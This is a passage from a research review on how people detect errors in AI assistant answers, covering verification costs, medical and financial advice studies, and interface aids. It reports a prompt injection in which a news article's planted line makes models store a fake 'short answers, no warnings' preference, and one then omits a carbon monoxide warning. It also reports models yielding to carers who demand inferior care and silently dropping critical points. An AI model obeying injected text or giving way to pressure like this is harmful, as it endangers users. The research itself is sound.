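| Chance of error | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the check finds it | 95% | 80% |
| Loss avoided | €12 | €12 |
| Expected benefit | €1.14 | €0.96 |
| Cost of the check | €0.03 (10 seconds) | €1.20 (6 minutes) |
| Worth doing? | Yes | No |

A user should read the line about the port, which takes 10 seconds, and trust the returns policy, which would take six minutes to check, if she cares equally about both and both are equally likely to be wrong. To an observer, she would seem to care about whether the recommendation fits her preferences but not whether it is accurate.

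If the earbuds cost €300, the expected benefit of checking the returns policy rises to €4.80, and the check is easily worthwhile. At the original price, it is worthwhile if the assistant is wrong more than one time in eight, or if a direct link to the shop's terms cuts the check to one minute.

The second term in the formula is close to zero when a user checks a plausible false claim by rereading the answer, so rereading is a poor check on facts, however little effort it takes. This may be why, in the small pilot by Zheng and colleagues, six of 21 people found a broken constraint and only one found a factual error.

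For medical questions, by contrast, checking the answer is usually worth the time. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors graded 888 answers from four chatbots and judged between 5% and 13% of them unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Even at the lowest rate, a call to a pharmacist would prevent an average of €20 of harm if it caught four in five unsafe answers and each would otherwise do €500 of harm. That is worth far more than 15 minutes of the caller's time.

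Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT and similar tools. About 11% of the users described adjusting their trust to what was at stake. One relied heavily on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases, but would never trust it on important questions in an unfamiliar field. These are self-reports, and most participants didn't mention stakes.

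The experiments also fit the formula fairly well. It takes a few seconds to see that a 10-cent ball and a bat costing $1 more add up to $1.20, but people may not bother when nothing depends on the answer. Payment and feedback together made people reject more wrong advice, as the formula predicts. Unpaid experiments may therefore exaggerate how many false claims people accept when their own money is involved.

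However, the formula only gives good results if the user can estimate the chance of error realistically, which is hard because someone who never checks rarely learns about the errors she missed. The car buyers in the AI group still thought the tool was reliable at the end of the experiment. If the cyclist believes that one answer in a hundred is wrong when the true figure is one in five, she will skip the fact check and think that was sensible.

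People may also lose track of what they are checking. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators grade chatbot answers on separate criteria over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance, and as the tasks grew denser they relied more on how well written an answer was. That would be a more serious problem than the effort of checking, because someone who mistakes relevance for correctness thinks she has already checked. The study is only suggestive, since the researchers changed the tasks and the grading sheets between rounds.

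### When it makes sense to defer

Shaw and Nave do not regard surrender as always irrational. They point out that following a system that is statistically better than you can be the best policy, and their own data support this. Suppose people would behave as they did in the first experiment however often the AI was right. With an AI that was right a share *a* of the time, their accuracy would be

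71% × *a* + 31.5% × (1 − *a*).

This exceeds the 45.8% that people scored without AI whenever *a* is above about 36%. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 67% of the puzzles right. They could have scored 90% by consulting it every time and copying its answer, so their main mistake would be ignoring the AI too often.

Participants' deference could have been sensible even though the advice was nearly always wrong, because they had no way of knowing how bad this model was on these questions. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the error rate rules this out, but as Guo and colleagues pointed out about over-reliance in general, following an adviser can be reasonable even when the advice turns out to be wrong. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the same film questions on stronger models, including GPT-5.5, the models frequently got five of the six right. Someone used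 to those models might reasonably have been about 76% confident.

The experiments do show the harm in deferring to an assistant when its advice is wrong. An assistant that is right 95% of the time overall may still be wrong most of the time about film props or one shop's returns policy. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether usually correct advice would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much. Such a reduction would mostly be an improvement.

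### When users can work out the answer themselves

People are better at catching errors when they have all the information they need to check. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Participants could follow the steps to work out whether the balls ended up in the right place, and they earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. Some plans came from a conventional search program that was always right. Others came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and half of those were wrong.

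Participants judged 88% of the program's plans correctly and 76% of GPT-4o's. The scores aren't directly comparable, because someone who accepted every plan would have scored 100% on the program's and 50% on GPT-4o's. If people were equally likely to reject a correct plan from either source, they accepted about 36% of GPT-4o's wrong plans. That is less than half the rate at which people followed wrong advice on Shaw and Nave's puzzles in the first experiment.

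Participants also put more trust in the source that was correct more often. Before seeing the verdict on a plan, they rated their trust in the program at 5.7 out of 7 and in GPT-4o at 4.0. They judged two plans from each source and saw a verdict after the first, so part of this gap may come from the verdicts rather than their own checking.

In another part of the study, participants chose a step from which GPT-4o should rewrite its plan. Trust was higher after the rewrite than with plain GPT-4o (4.5 against 3.9), and participants judged fewer plans correctly (69% against 76%), but neither difference was significant. If both were real, they would resemble what Zheng and colleagues found with clarifying questions, where having some say in the answer made people more willing to accept it.

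The robot task shows that people can assess correctness when they have the means, the time and a reason to do so. It is weaker evidence about shopping, because the plan and the goal were both on the page. Comparing them was more like checking a constraint than finding out whether a shop's terms are real.

### Medical answers

Patients usually can't tell whether a medical answer is correct just by reading it, so they have to rely on what they already know. In two studies, members of the public judged such answers, and the results were very different.

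In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a much older model, answer real questions from a health website. Four doctors rated the answers for accuracy. Then 96 people read a selection without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written each one. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) surveyed 115 people, who read 15 short chatbot answers about five common problems, such as heartburn and chest pain. Five of the answers were inaccurate.

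| | Accurate AI answers accepted | Inaccurate AI answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues (share called valid) | 95% | 87% | 0.5 |
| Denecke and Gabarron (share who agreed that the advice was accurate) | 75% | 23% | 1.4 |

In the first study, people judged the AI's inaccurate answers valid more often than doctors' answers (81%), although the difference was not significant. They were also about as inclined to follow the AI's inaccurate advice (3.9 out of 5) as its accurate advice (4.0).

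The 87% probably overstates how badly people judged the answers. An answer counted as inaccurate if most of the doctors rated it "maybe" or worse, so the inaccurate answers included some that the doctors merely had doubts about. Calling a doubtful answer valid is a smaller mistake than accepting a false one.

The 23% probably makes people look better at spotting wrong answers than they are. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI write wrong answers on purpose, and these may have been cruder than a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. They also showed everyone the answers in the same order. If that order matched the paper's numbering, each wrong answer came just after an accurate answer to the same problem, so participants could spot a contradiction without medical knowledge. The researchers judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review.

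Acceptance of the wrong answers also varied by problem, from 11% for heartburn to 27% for chest pain and 36% for a headache with disturbed vision. People may be better at catching errors about familiar complaints. If so, they would miss more errors about the less familiar ones, which are often more dangerous. But each problem had only one wrong answer, so differences in wording could explain the variation just as well.

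Both studies gave people a finished answer, but in real use the answer depends on what the patient tells the chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what was wrong and what to do. Some had help from one of three chatbots, including GPT-4o, and others used whatever source they liked. According to AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026), the chatbots on their own got the right answer almost 95% of the time. Yet Bean and colleagues concluded that people were better off with an online search or their own judgement.

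The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reported that about half the mistakes seemed to start with participants leaving out important symptoms or giving too little detail. It also quoted OpenAI as saying that it had since retired the model in the study and that its newer models are much better at health questions. Better models may ask for the missing details more often. But if a patient with chest pain mentions only indigestion, an answer about antacids can match everything she typed and be accurate about indigestion, so she will find no error however carefully she checks.

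## When the stated preference is a poor guide to what suits the user

People can describe their own preferences poorly. For example, a saver who calls himself adventurous may sell everything the first time the market falls. If an assistant finds him the risky fund he asked for and describes it accurately, the advice is still unsuitable.

A stated preference can be a poor guide because the user misstates it, because the assistant records it wrongly, or because the assistant records it correctly but lets it outweigh everything else it knows about the user. Most of the evidence comes from investment advice, where regulators require advisers to recommend what is suitable for the client.

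### Saying what you want

In 2007 and 2009, the US Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same people how much financial risk they were willing to take, offering four answers that ranged from "substantial" risk to none. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, report that 41% gave a different answer the second time. Some had probably changed their minds, since the financial crisis fell between the interviews, but the average answer barely moved. In a smaller study with no crisis in between, a third of 109 people changed their answer by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10 within six months.

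People also lose information when they write their preferences down for an AI. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 US adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 similar choices themselves, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict.

| What the AI knew about the person | Later choices it predicted correctly |
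|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

The three-point gap is small, but the instructions added only six points to what the AI could guess about anybody, so the choices, which added nine, helped half again as much. Two carefully selected earlier choices worked as well as the instructions. The instructions probably did worse because of how people wrote them, since an AI that saw the same choices wrote instructions that worked about as well as the choices. The gap was widest for people whose choices departed most from the standard economic theory of risk, perhaps because their preferences need more explanation.

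Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. The AI's predictions were more accurate when based on choices for 46% of participants and when based on instructions for 28%. When participants had to pick one method for the AI to use, 56% of those for whom the methods differed in accuracy picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

People's choices can also be a poor guide to their interests. Ellis and Huang's test rewards an AI for predicting what people will do, even if they will regret it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conv-FinRe* that investors often react to short-term market swings in ways that conflict with their long-term goals. They therefore scored AI models' rankings of ten stocks once against what each user bought and once against what suited that user's attitude to risk. Models that did well on suitability often did badly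 at matching what users bought.

Wang and colleagues estimated attitudes to risk by assuming that a user values a stock by its recent return, minus one penalty for how much its price varied and another for its largest fall. They inferred the size of each user's penalties from the same purchases they consider unreliable, and they had only ten users. The distinction between preference and suitability is useful, but their standard of suitability depends on the choices it is meant to correct.

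### When the assistant records it wrongly

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues tested whether an AI adviser could work out what clients wanted and help them choose investments. Each participant played an investor described in 150 to 200 words. One of the three investors wanted stable returns from established companies that pay regular dividends.

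The adviser first interviewed the participant to find out three preferences in the description. The participant then discussed four stocks with the adviser, one at a time, and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had scored every stock by how many of the investor's preferences it met, which gave a correct ranking for comparison. The adviser ran on Llama-3.1 8B, which was a small model even in late 2024, when the experiment took place.

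In the interviews, the adviser got 70% of the preferences right, compared with 85% for a human expert and 50% for guessing. It did as well as the expert with an investor interested in growing healthcare companies, but scored only 53% with a risk-taker looking for undervalued companies. Some mistakes occurred because participants confused "growth" stocks with "value" stocks. In other cases, the adviser recorded something different from what participants had said, especially when they were unsure or contradicted themselves.

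The table shows how closely participants' rankings matched the expert's. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, −1 means it is reversed, and random rankings average 0. With four stocks, swapping two adjacent ones lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8.

| Adviser | All participants | Most preferences recorded correctly | Most recorded wrongly or missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 0.11 | – | – |
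| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Personalised, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

The first two rows come from 29 people who tried both advisers, and the other two from a separate group of 31. Personalisation was associated with significantly better rankings when the adviser had understood the client (0.48 against 0.11), but Takayanagi and colleagues report no significant gain for the whole group.

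They conclude that an adviser with the wrong preferences steers clients towards the wrong stocks. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The published averages imply that the −0.23 is the average for about seven people. If seven people ranked four stocks at random, their average would be that low or lower about one time in six. The clients whom the adviser misunderstood may also have differed from the others to begin with. Someone who confuses growth and value stocks is likely both to mislead the adviser and to rank the stocks badly.

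Participants rated the personalised adviser about the same as the one that knew nothing about them. They gave the statement "The advisor understands my needs" 5.72 out of 7 for the personalised adviser and 5.76 for the other. Only one of the seven ratings differed significantly, with the personalised adviser scoring higher for the financial knowledge it provided (5.97 against 5.52). Everyone had answered the interview questions before meeting either adviser, so they may have felt understood simply because they had been asked. They were also playing a part, and a real investor might notice more quickly that an adviser was ignoring her.

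The adviser's personality had a clearer effect on how willing participants were to use it. They rated the extroverted adviser 5.46 and the conscientious one 4.89 on this measure, although they ranked the stocks less well with the extroverted adviser's help. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks. The researchers see a risk that people will trust worse advisers more. However, they chose the sample size to detect differences in ratings, and they report no test of the difference in rankings (0.12 against 0.26). With about 30 people, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

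### When one answer outweighs the rest

An assistant can record a preference correctly and still rely on it too much. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) distinguishes a client's *willingness* to take financial risk from her *capacity* for it, which depends on things like her savings and when she will need the money. A 70-year-old who needs her savings in two years may be willing to take risks she can't afford.

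Ross and Lo gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented clients and asked them to build each client a portfolio from a list of 20 products. The clients' characteristics varied almost independently, so a risk-tolerant client was about as likely to be old as young. The researchers then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict the AI's recommendations and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction. For the percentage of the portfolio in stocks, the client's self-reported risk tolerance made up 88% of the total contribution with GPT-4o and 55% with the newer GPT-5.4. Letting GPT-5.4 search the web lowered risk tolerance's contribution only to 51% and made the portfolios more alike across clients.

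These figures do not show that the portfolios were wrong. Risk tolerance should affect how much someone holds in stocks, and nobody knows the right amount for a given client. Ross and Lo argue that the right rule should not depend mostly on one answer. GPT-5.4 came closer to this than GPT-4o. Its recommendations for cash, for instance, depended most on how much money the client had readily available.

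Bakshi and colleagues measured how much an assistant's advice changes when it relies heavily on an answer that people often change. They had seven newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, advise 800 real households from the US survey twice, first with the household's 2007 risk answer and then with its 2009 answer, keeping everything else the same. The average shift in the recommended share in stocks ranged from 10 to 16 percentage points across the models, and from 24 to 35 points among people whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical prompt changed the recommended share by no more than about 4 points.

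Some movement is reasonable, because a new answer may reflect a new attitude. Let ρ be the correlation between people's first and second answers, and R² the share of the variation in answers that facts such as age and income predict. If changes between the two answers are random noise, then for each level the answer moves, the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude should move by

λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33.

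A client who moves up one level is thus probably only about a third of a level bolder. By this standard, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as they should have. This assumes that a model shows its full response to a client's attitude when told that the answer is very reliable. If many of the changes were genuine, the excess would be smaller. With a correlation of 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, the models would have moved their advice 1.1 to 1.5 times as far as they should have.

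The swings averaged 20 points for clients under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 or over. Younger clients changed their answers more often, and the models' output also shifted more when they did.

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results. They asked about 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, then simulated the lives of people who followed GPT-5.2's replies. On the whole, following the advice would bring people's behaviour closer to what economic theory recommends. Almost everyone would own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and have more than $10,000 saved by age 30. An assistant that only told people what they wanted to hear would be unlikely to produce these results.

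The advice still depended on how people asked. In the simulation, average wealth at 60 was about 5% higher with requests from people with high financial literacy than with requests from those with low literacy. A structured prompt that described the person's finances in detail and asked for life-cycle planning improved some of the advice. The people who know least about money may therefore get somewhat less out of an assistant, even if they do better with it than they would alone.

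### When the user keeps asking for worse care

In medicine, clinical guidelines provide a standard that doesn't depend on what the user wants. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, used such guidelines to build 450 cases about children, older adults and animals. A simulated carer either asked neutral questions or kept asking for an inferior option. The table shows how often a model gave inappropriate advice within five replies, counting only cases where its first answer to the neutral question was appropriate.

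| Model | Neutral questions | Carer wants the inferior option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 70% |

These models mostly gave appropriate advice at first. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of cases in its first reply, but in 42% after a single follow-up. Real carers may be less persistent than simulated ones. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because an AI judged the replies. In a sample of the cases, the carer's preference raised the failure rate by 47 points according to the AI judge, but by 20 and 17 points according to two medical trainees.

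In cases about older adults, the preference did about as much damage when the patient expressed it (35 points) as when the patient's adult child did (33 points). When a carer was asking, the models checked what the patient wanted in less than a fifth of the replies that the researchers examined.

### Preferences that an assistant remembers

Assistants with memory can apply a preference to questions the user wasn't thinking of when she stated it. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five inexpensive models 100 everyday questions, each with two or three points the user needed to know before deciding. In one condition, the assistant's memory included the line "Prefers short, simple answers".

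| Model | Answers missing a critical point | With the stored preference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

With the preference stored, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The user could confirm that such an answer was short, as she had asked, and that every sentence in it was true, and still not learn about the danger.

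A saved preference can also come from a web page rather than the user. Cahyono had the models summarise a news article containing a line that told AI assistants the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's preference every time. Gemini later told someone with an attached garage to put a petrol generator "Under an eave or awning", and did not mention carbon monoxide.

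The stored preference for short answers also led models to make choices for the user. Twenty of the questions, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance, depended on the user's priorities. With the preference stored, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of answers and DeepSeek did in 33%, while the models almost never did this when the preference was absent.

The experiment had no human readers, so it does not show that anyone would make worse decisions. GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each reply. About a fifth of its plans were harmful or uninformed, with or without the stored preference for short answers. However, it could fill many of the gaps in the replies from its own knowledge, which a person asking about an unfamiliar subject often can't do.

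### Should an assistant overrule the user?

If stated preferences are this unreliable, an assistant could try to act on what it thinks the user really needs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a limited version of this idea in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024). He proposes AI "choice engines" that would help people overcome missing information and biases that lead them to make choices that leave them worse off later. These tools would still leave people much freedom to choose, because people care about different things. Sunstein also warns that self-interested companies could use the same technology to exploit people's biases.

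In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein argues that choice engines can make people better off while preserving their autonomy and respecting their dignity. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. It reads the classical liberal case for free choice as assuming that people know their own interests best, and Sunstein's case as assuming that an AI may know better. People would then keep the right to refuse the AI's advice but have less and less reason to do so.

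The evidence so far gives little reason to think an assistant can predict users' preferences well enough to overrule them. Given 13 of a person's choices, the AI in Ellis and Huang's experiment mispredicted about a quarter of their next choices, even though each had only two options. Some of those errors reflect people's own inconsistency, but an assistant that overruled users based on such predictions would make the same errors.

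Bakshi and colleagues show that an assistant can overrule a client's stated preference by accident. They added a line to the prompt warning the models that people often change their answer about risk. This made most models' advice steadier, but it also moved clients towards a middling portfolio. Clients who had said they would take no financial risk were advised to hold 22% in stocks on average, up from 4%. That might be a useful correction if a client had picked the wrong answer, but if the client meant it, the assistant had ignored a clear instruction. It could not tell from one answer which was the case.

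The distinction between willingness and capacity helps here. An assistant can tell a cautious 30-year-old that inflation may erode her cash over the next 35 years, because that is a matter of fact. But it is up to her how much anxiety she will accept for a higher expected return. Other cases are less clear, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises but does not answer the question of who would have the standing to define a user's long-term good, whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions.

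### Asking and telling

An assistant can often avoid overruling the user by asking her. Bakshi and colleagues tried this with 200 households whose latest risk answer differed by one level from their previous one. When the models advised straight away, the change moved the recommended share in stocks by 33.5 points on average. In another version, the adviser first asked about the change and a scripted client replied. If the client had picked the new answer by mistake, the recommended share ended up only 1.9 points from where it would have been without the mistake. If the change was deliberate, the models responded to it slightly more strongly than when they advised without asking.

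That is close to a best case, because the researchers supplied the question and the client's replies were unambiguous. Real clients may not know the answer, like the participants who confused growth and value stocks. An assistant might learn more by offering them two concrete options, since the AI in Ellis and Huang's experiment learned as much from two choices as from a written description. However, people may check an answer less carefully when the assistant has asked them questions first.

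Disclosure is useful when the assistant has already left something out or made an assumption. Cahyono told the models to keep anything that could change the user's decision and to mention when they had left out details. In a test with strong cues to keep answers simple, silent omissions fell to between 2% and 8% of answers. But Gemini still left out a critical point in 58% of its answers, down from 68%. Having it list the essential points before it saw the user's profile reduced this to 44%. A user who sees a note that details are missing can ask for them, but the note doesn't show which ones matter.

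*Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers people's needs from how they behave, suggests letting users edit what the system proposes. It also warns that AI systems often phrase their output so authoritatively that users don't see the subjective judgements behind it. An assistant could make such a judgement visible to the cyclist who wants the strongest noise cancelling. It could recommend the headphones, say that they would mask the sound of traffic and ask whether she rides on roads. She could still choose them, perhaps for the train.

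A warning does less good when someone other than the user bears the consequences. In one of Mishra and colleagues' cases, Claude Sonnet 5 still objected on clinical grounds to giving a baby unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for spit-up, but offered it to the parent anyway. In the children's cases, the researchers also told the models to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the carer's wishes. This lowered failure rates when the simulated parent argued for inferior care, from 57% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

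## Interface changes meant to help users find errors

Warnings, explanations and extra steps help users find errors only if they improve discrimination (d′), the ability to tell true claims from false ones. For example, a red mark beside a false returns policy helps only if red marks appear less often beside true claims. Some interface changes may only move the acceptance threshold (c), which is how readily users accept any claim, true or false. A company could do the same by telling users to trust the assistant more or less.

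### Colouring the doubtful figures

Spatharioti and colleagues ran a second car-buying experiment, with 120 people, after nobody in the first questioned an implausibly small cargo space. Each person made three choices between SUVs using an AI search tool, which this time ran on GPT-3, an even older model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and for one group the tool coloured a measurement red if GPT-3 had given its digits a probability of 50% or less. A second group saw the red marks plus green ones on all other measurements, and a third saw plain text.

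The tool was mostly right on the first two choices. On the third, it again tended to give the cargo space with the back seats up.

| | Plain text | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the misleading choice | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Searches on that choice | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Reliability rating (out of 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Experience rating (out of 5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Both colour schemes significantly improved accuracy on the misleading choice and made people take longer over it. Ratings did not differ significantly from those for plain text, but with about 40 people in each group, a real drop of half a point could easily go undetected.

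The improvement came mostly from second searches. Among people whose first search asked for the whole comparison, those with plain text made a meaningful follow-up search in 2 of 19 cases when the answer was right and 2 of 19 when it was wrong, so they evidently could not tell the difference. Those with colours did so in 5 of 24 cases when the answer was right and 15 of 31 when it was wrong. They searched again mainly when they needed to, so the colours did help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Still, more than four in ten of the people with colours chose the wrong car.

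The experiment gave the colours two advantages they would not always have in ordinary use. The researchers supplied the tool with the true measurements for everything except the first search on the third choice, so the errors tended to come with a low probability, and searching again returned the right figure. An ordinary assistant may repeat its mistake when asked again, so if the cyclist sees a red mark on the returns policy, she should open the shop's terms.

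### What a warning needs from the model

A coloured mark showing the model's confidence helps users find errors only if that confidence is usually lower for false claims than for true ones. A percentage has to meet a stricter standard, since about 70% of the claims marked "70%" should be true.

Suppose that an assistant makes 100 claims, of which 10 are false.

| | Good detector | Poor detector |
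|---|---|---|
| False claims marked | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| True claims marked | 9 of 90 | 27 of 90 |
| Chance that a marked claim is false | 47% | 16% |
| Chance that an unmarked claim is false | 2% | 7% |

With the poor detector, a user has to check 32 claims to find five errors, and will probably give up. She may also assume that the assistant has checked the unmarked claims, although 7% of them are false.

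The probability a model assigns to its text is an unreliable basis for such marks because it measures how predictable the wording is, and false claims can be predictable. If most shops refund opened earbuds for 30 days, a model may well write "30 days" with high probability about a shop that doesn't. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities don't track errors perfectly. They had to use the older GPT-3 because the probabilities weren't available for GPT-3.5.

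Another approach is to have a second program compare each sentence of an AI's answer with a source. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people answer quiz questions about a fictional company's documents, using an AI's answer to a query and the documents themselves, which they could open. The researchers had planted sentences that contradicted the documents or were not supported by them. GPT-5 checked every sentence, and the displays differed only in how much of the results they showed.

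| Display | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No marks | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Two colours and a written reason for each mark | 86.9% |

All three kinds of marking worked better than no marking, but adding a second colour or written reasons brought no further significant gain. Participants still ranked displays with more information as more useful. They opened the documents about 9 times per 20 answers when they had written reasons and 12 times with the two colours alone. The evidence for that difference is weak, though some participants said the reasons let them answer immediately. A company that chose its display by asking users would pick the one with written reasons, even though it showed no significant benefit over colours alone. With only 12 participants, a real benefit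 is still possible.

The detector in this experiment was very accurate, marking all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones, yet people still got about one question in eight wrong. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, was 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. Kamei and colleagues cite an earlier test on other material in which the score was only 0.71.

They also ran an extra round to test what happens when the marks are wrong, reversing the detector's verdicts for half the answers. Participants got 79% of the questions right when the verdicts were reversed and 90% when they weren't. The two halves used different questions, so the reversed marks may not account for the whole gap.

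### Showing more of the AI's assessment

Another idea is to show users the separate judgements behind the AI's advice, so that they can see when these conflict. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable. The AI's overall verdict was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw two partial verdicts, one from the photographs and one from the specifications.

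| | Overall verdict only | With partial verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 70% | 75% |
| Wrong advice followed | 58% | 64% |
| d′ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| c | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Participants with the fuller display followed more advice of both kinds and were no better at telling right from wrong.

Almost all of the change occurred when the two partial verdicts agreed. In those cases, the display raised the share of wrong advice that people followed from 62.5% to 75%. It made almost no difference when the verdicts conflicted, which was when the researchers had expected it to help.

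In this study, agreement between the partial verdicts didn't indicate whether the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not. Participants didn't know that. The display also made the partial verdicts look as if they came from two sources, when both came from the same model.

Participants who saw both written explanations and partial verdicts made the right decision 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw neither. They improved because they followed the AI more, which would have made their decisions worse if the AI had been right less often than they were.

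### Explanations and source links

Much of the research before 2025 found that explanations make people follow an AI more, whether it is right or wrong. The used-car experiment mostly repeats that result. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared the effects of explanations and source links. It gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI answered half of them correctly. Its answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both. In the table, d′ and c come from the pooled acceptance rates.

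| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The negative values of d′ occur because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.002). Links therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their ability to do so was very low to begin with, and people with links still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

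Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. People accepted 63% of wrong answers when they opened a link and 76% when they didn't. They also spent longer on the question when they opened one (2.1 minutes against 1.1). People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful.

Links can also reassure people who don't read them. Several participants wrote that an answer with sources seemed more credible. When the AI was wrong, links raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, so those who still accepted the error may have been more confident in it.

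The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and participants were not supposed to search for anything else. A link to the shop's own terms would help the cyclist in the same way, but a link to an old review might only make a false claim look better supported.

Explanations helped people find errors when they contained a contradiction. In one, the AI said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. While designing their experiments, Spatharioti and colleagues also noticed that odd figures were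 easier to spot when the tool was asked to show its work. Better models will probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave users with fewer clues.

### Warnings and forced thinking

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they see or accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or must name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. It describes an influential earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong. The designs that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that in some studies forcing made people defer to the AI more, and mentions doctors who tire of constant alerts.

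Over-reliance might also fall because people become less willing to accept any advice, right or wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measured both how often people accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice. About 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and answered again. One group saw plain advice, another saw it with a reminder to verify the information, and a third saw it with highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth group read an argument that never stated its answer, so they had to work out which option it supported. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

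| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Low-probability words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated each significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but people seemed to follow right advice less often as well. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (p = 0.04). None of the three changes improved that ratio in a second task, in which people estimated quantities, so the reminder's earlier result may be due to chance.

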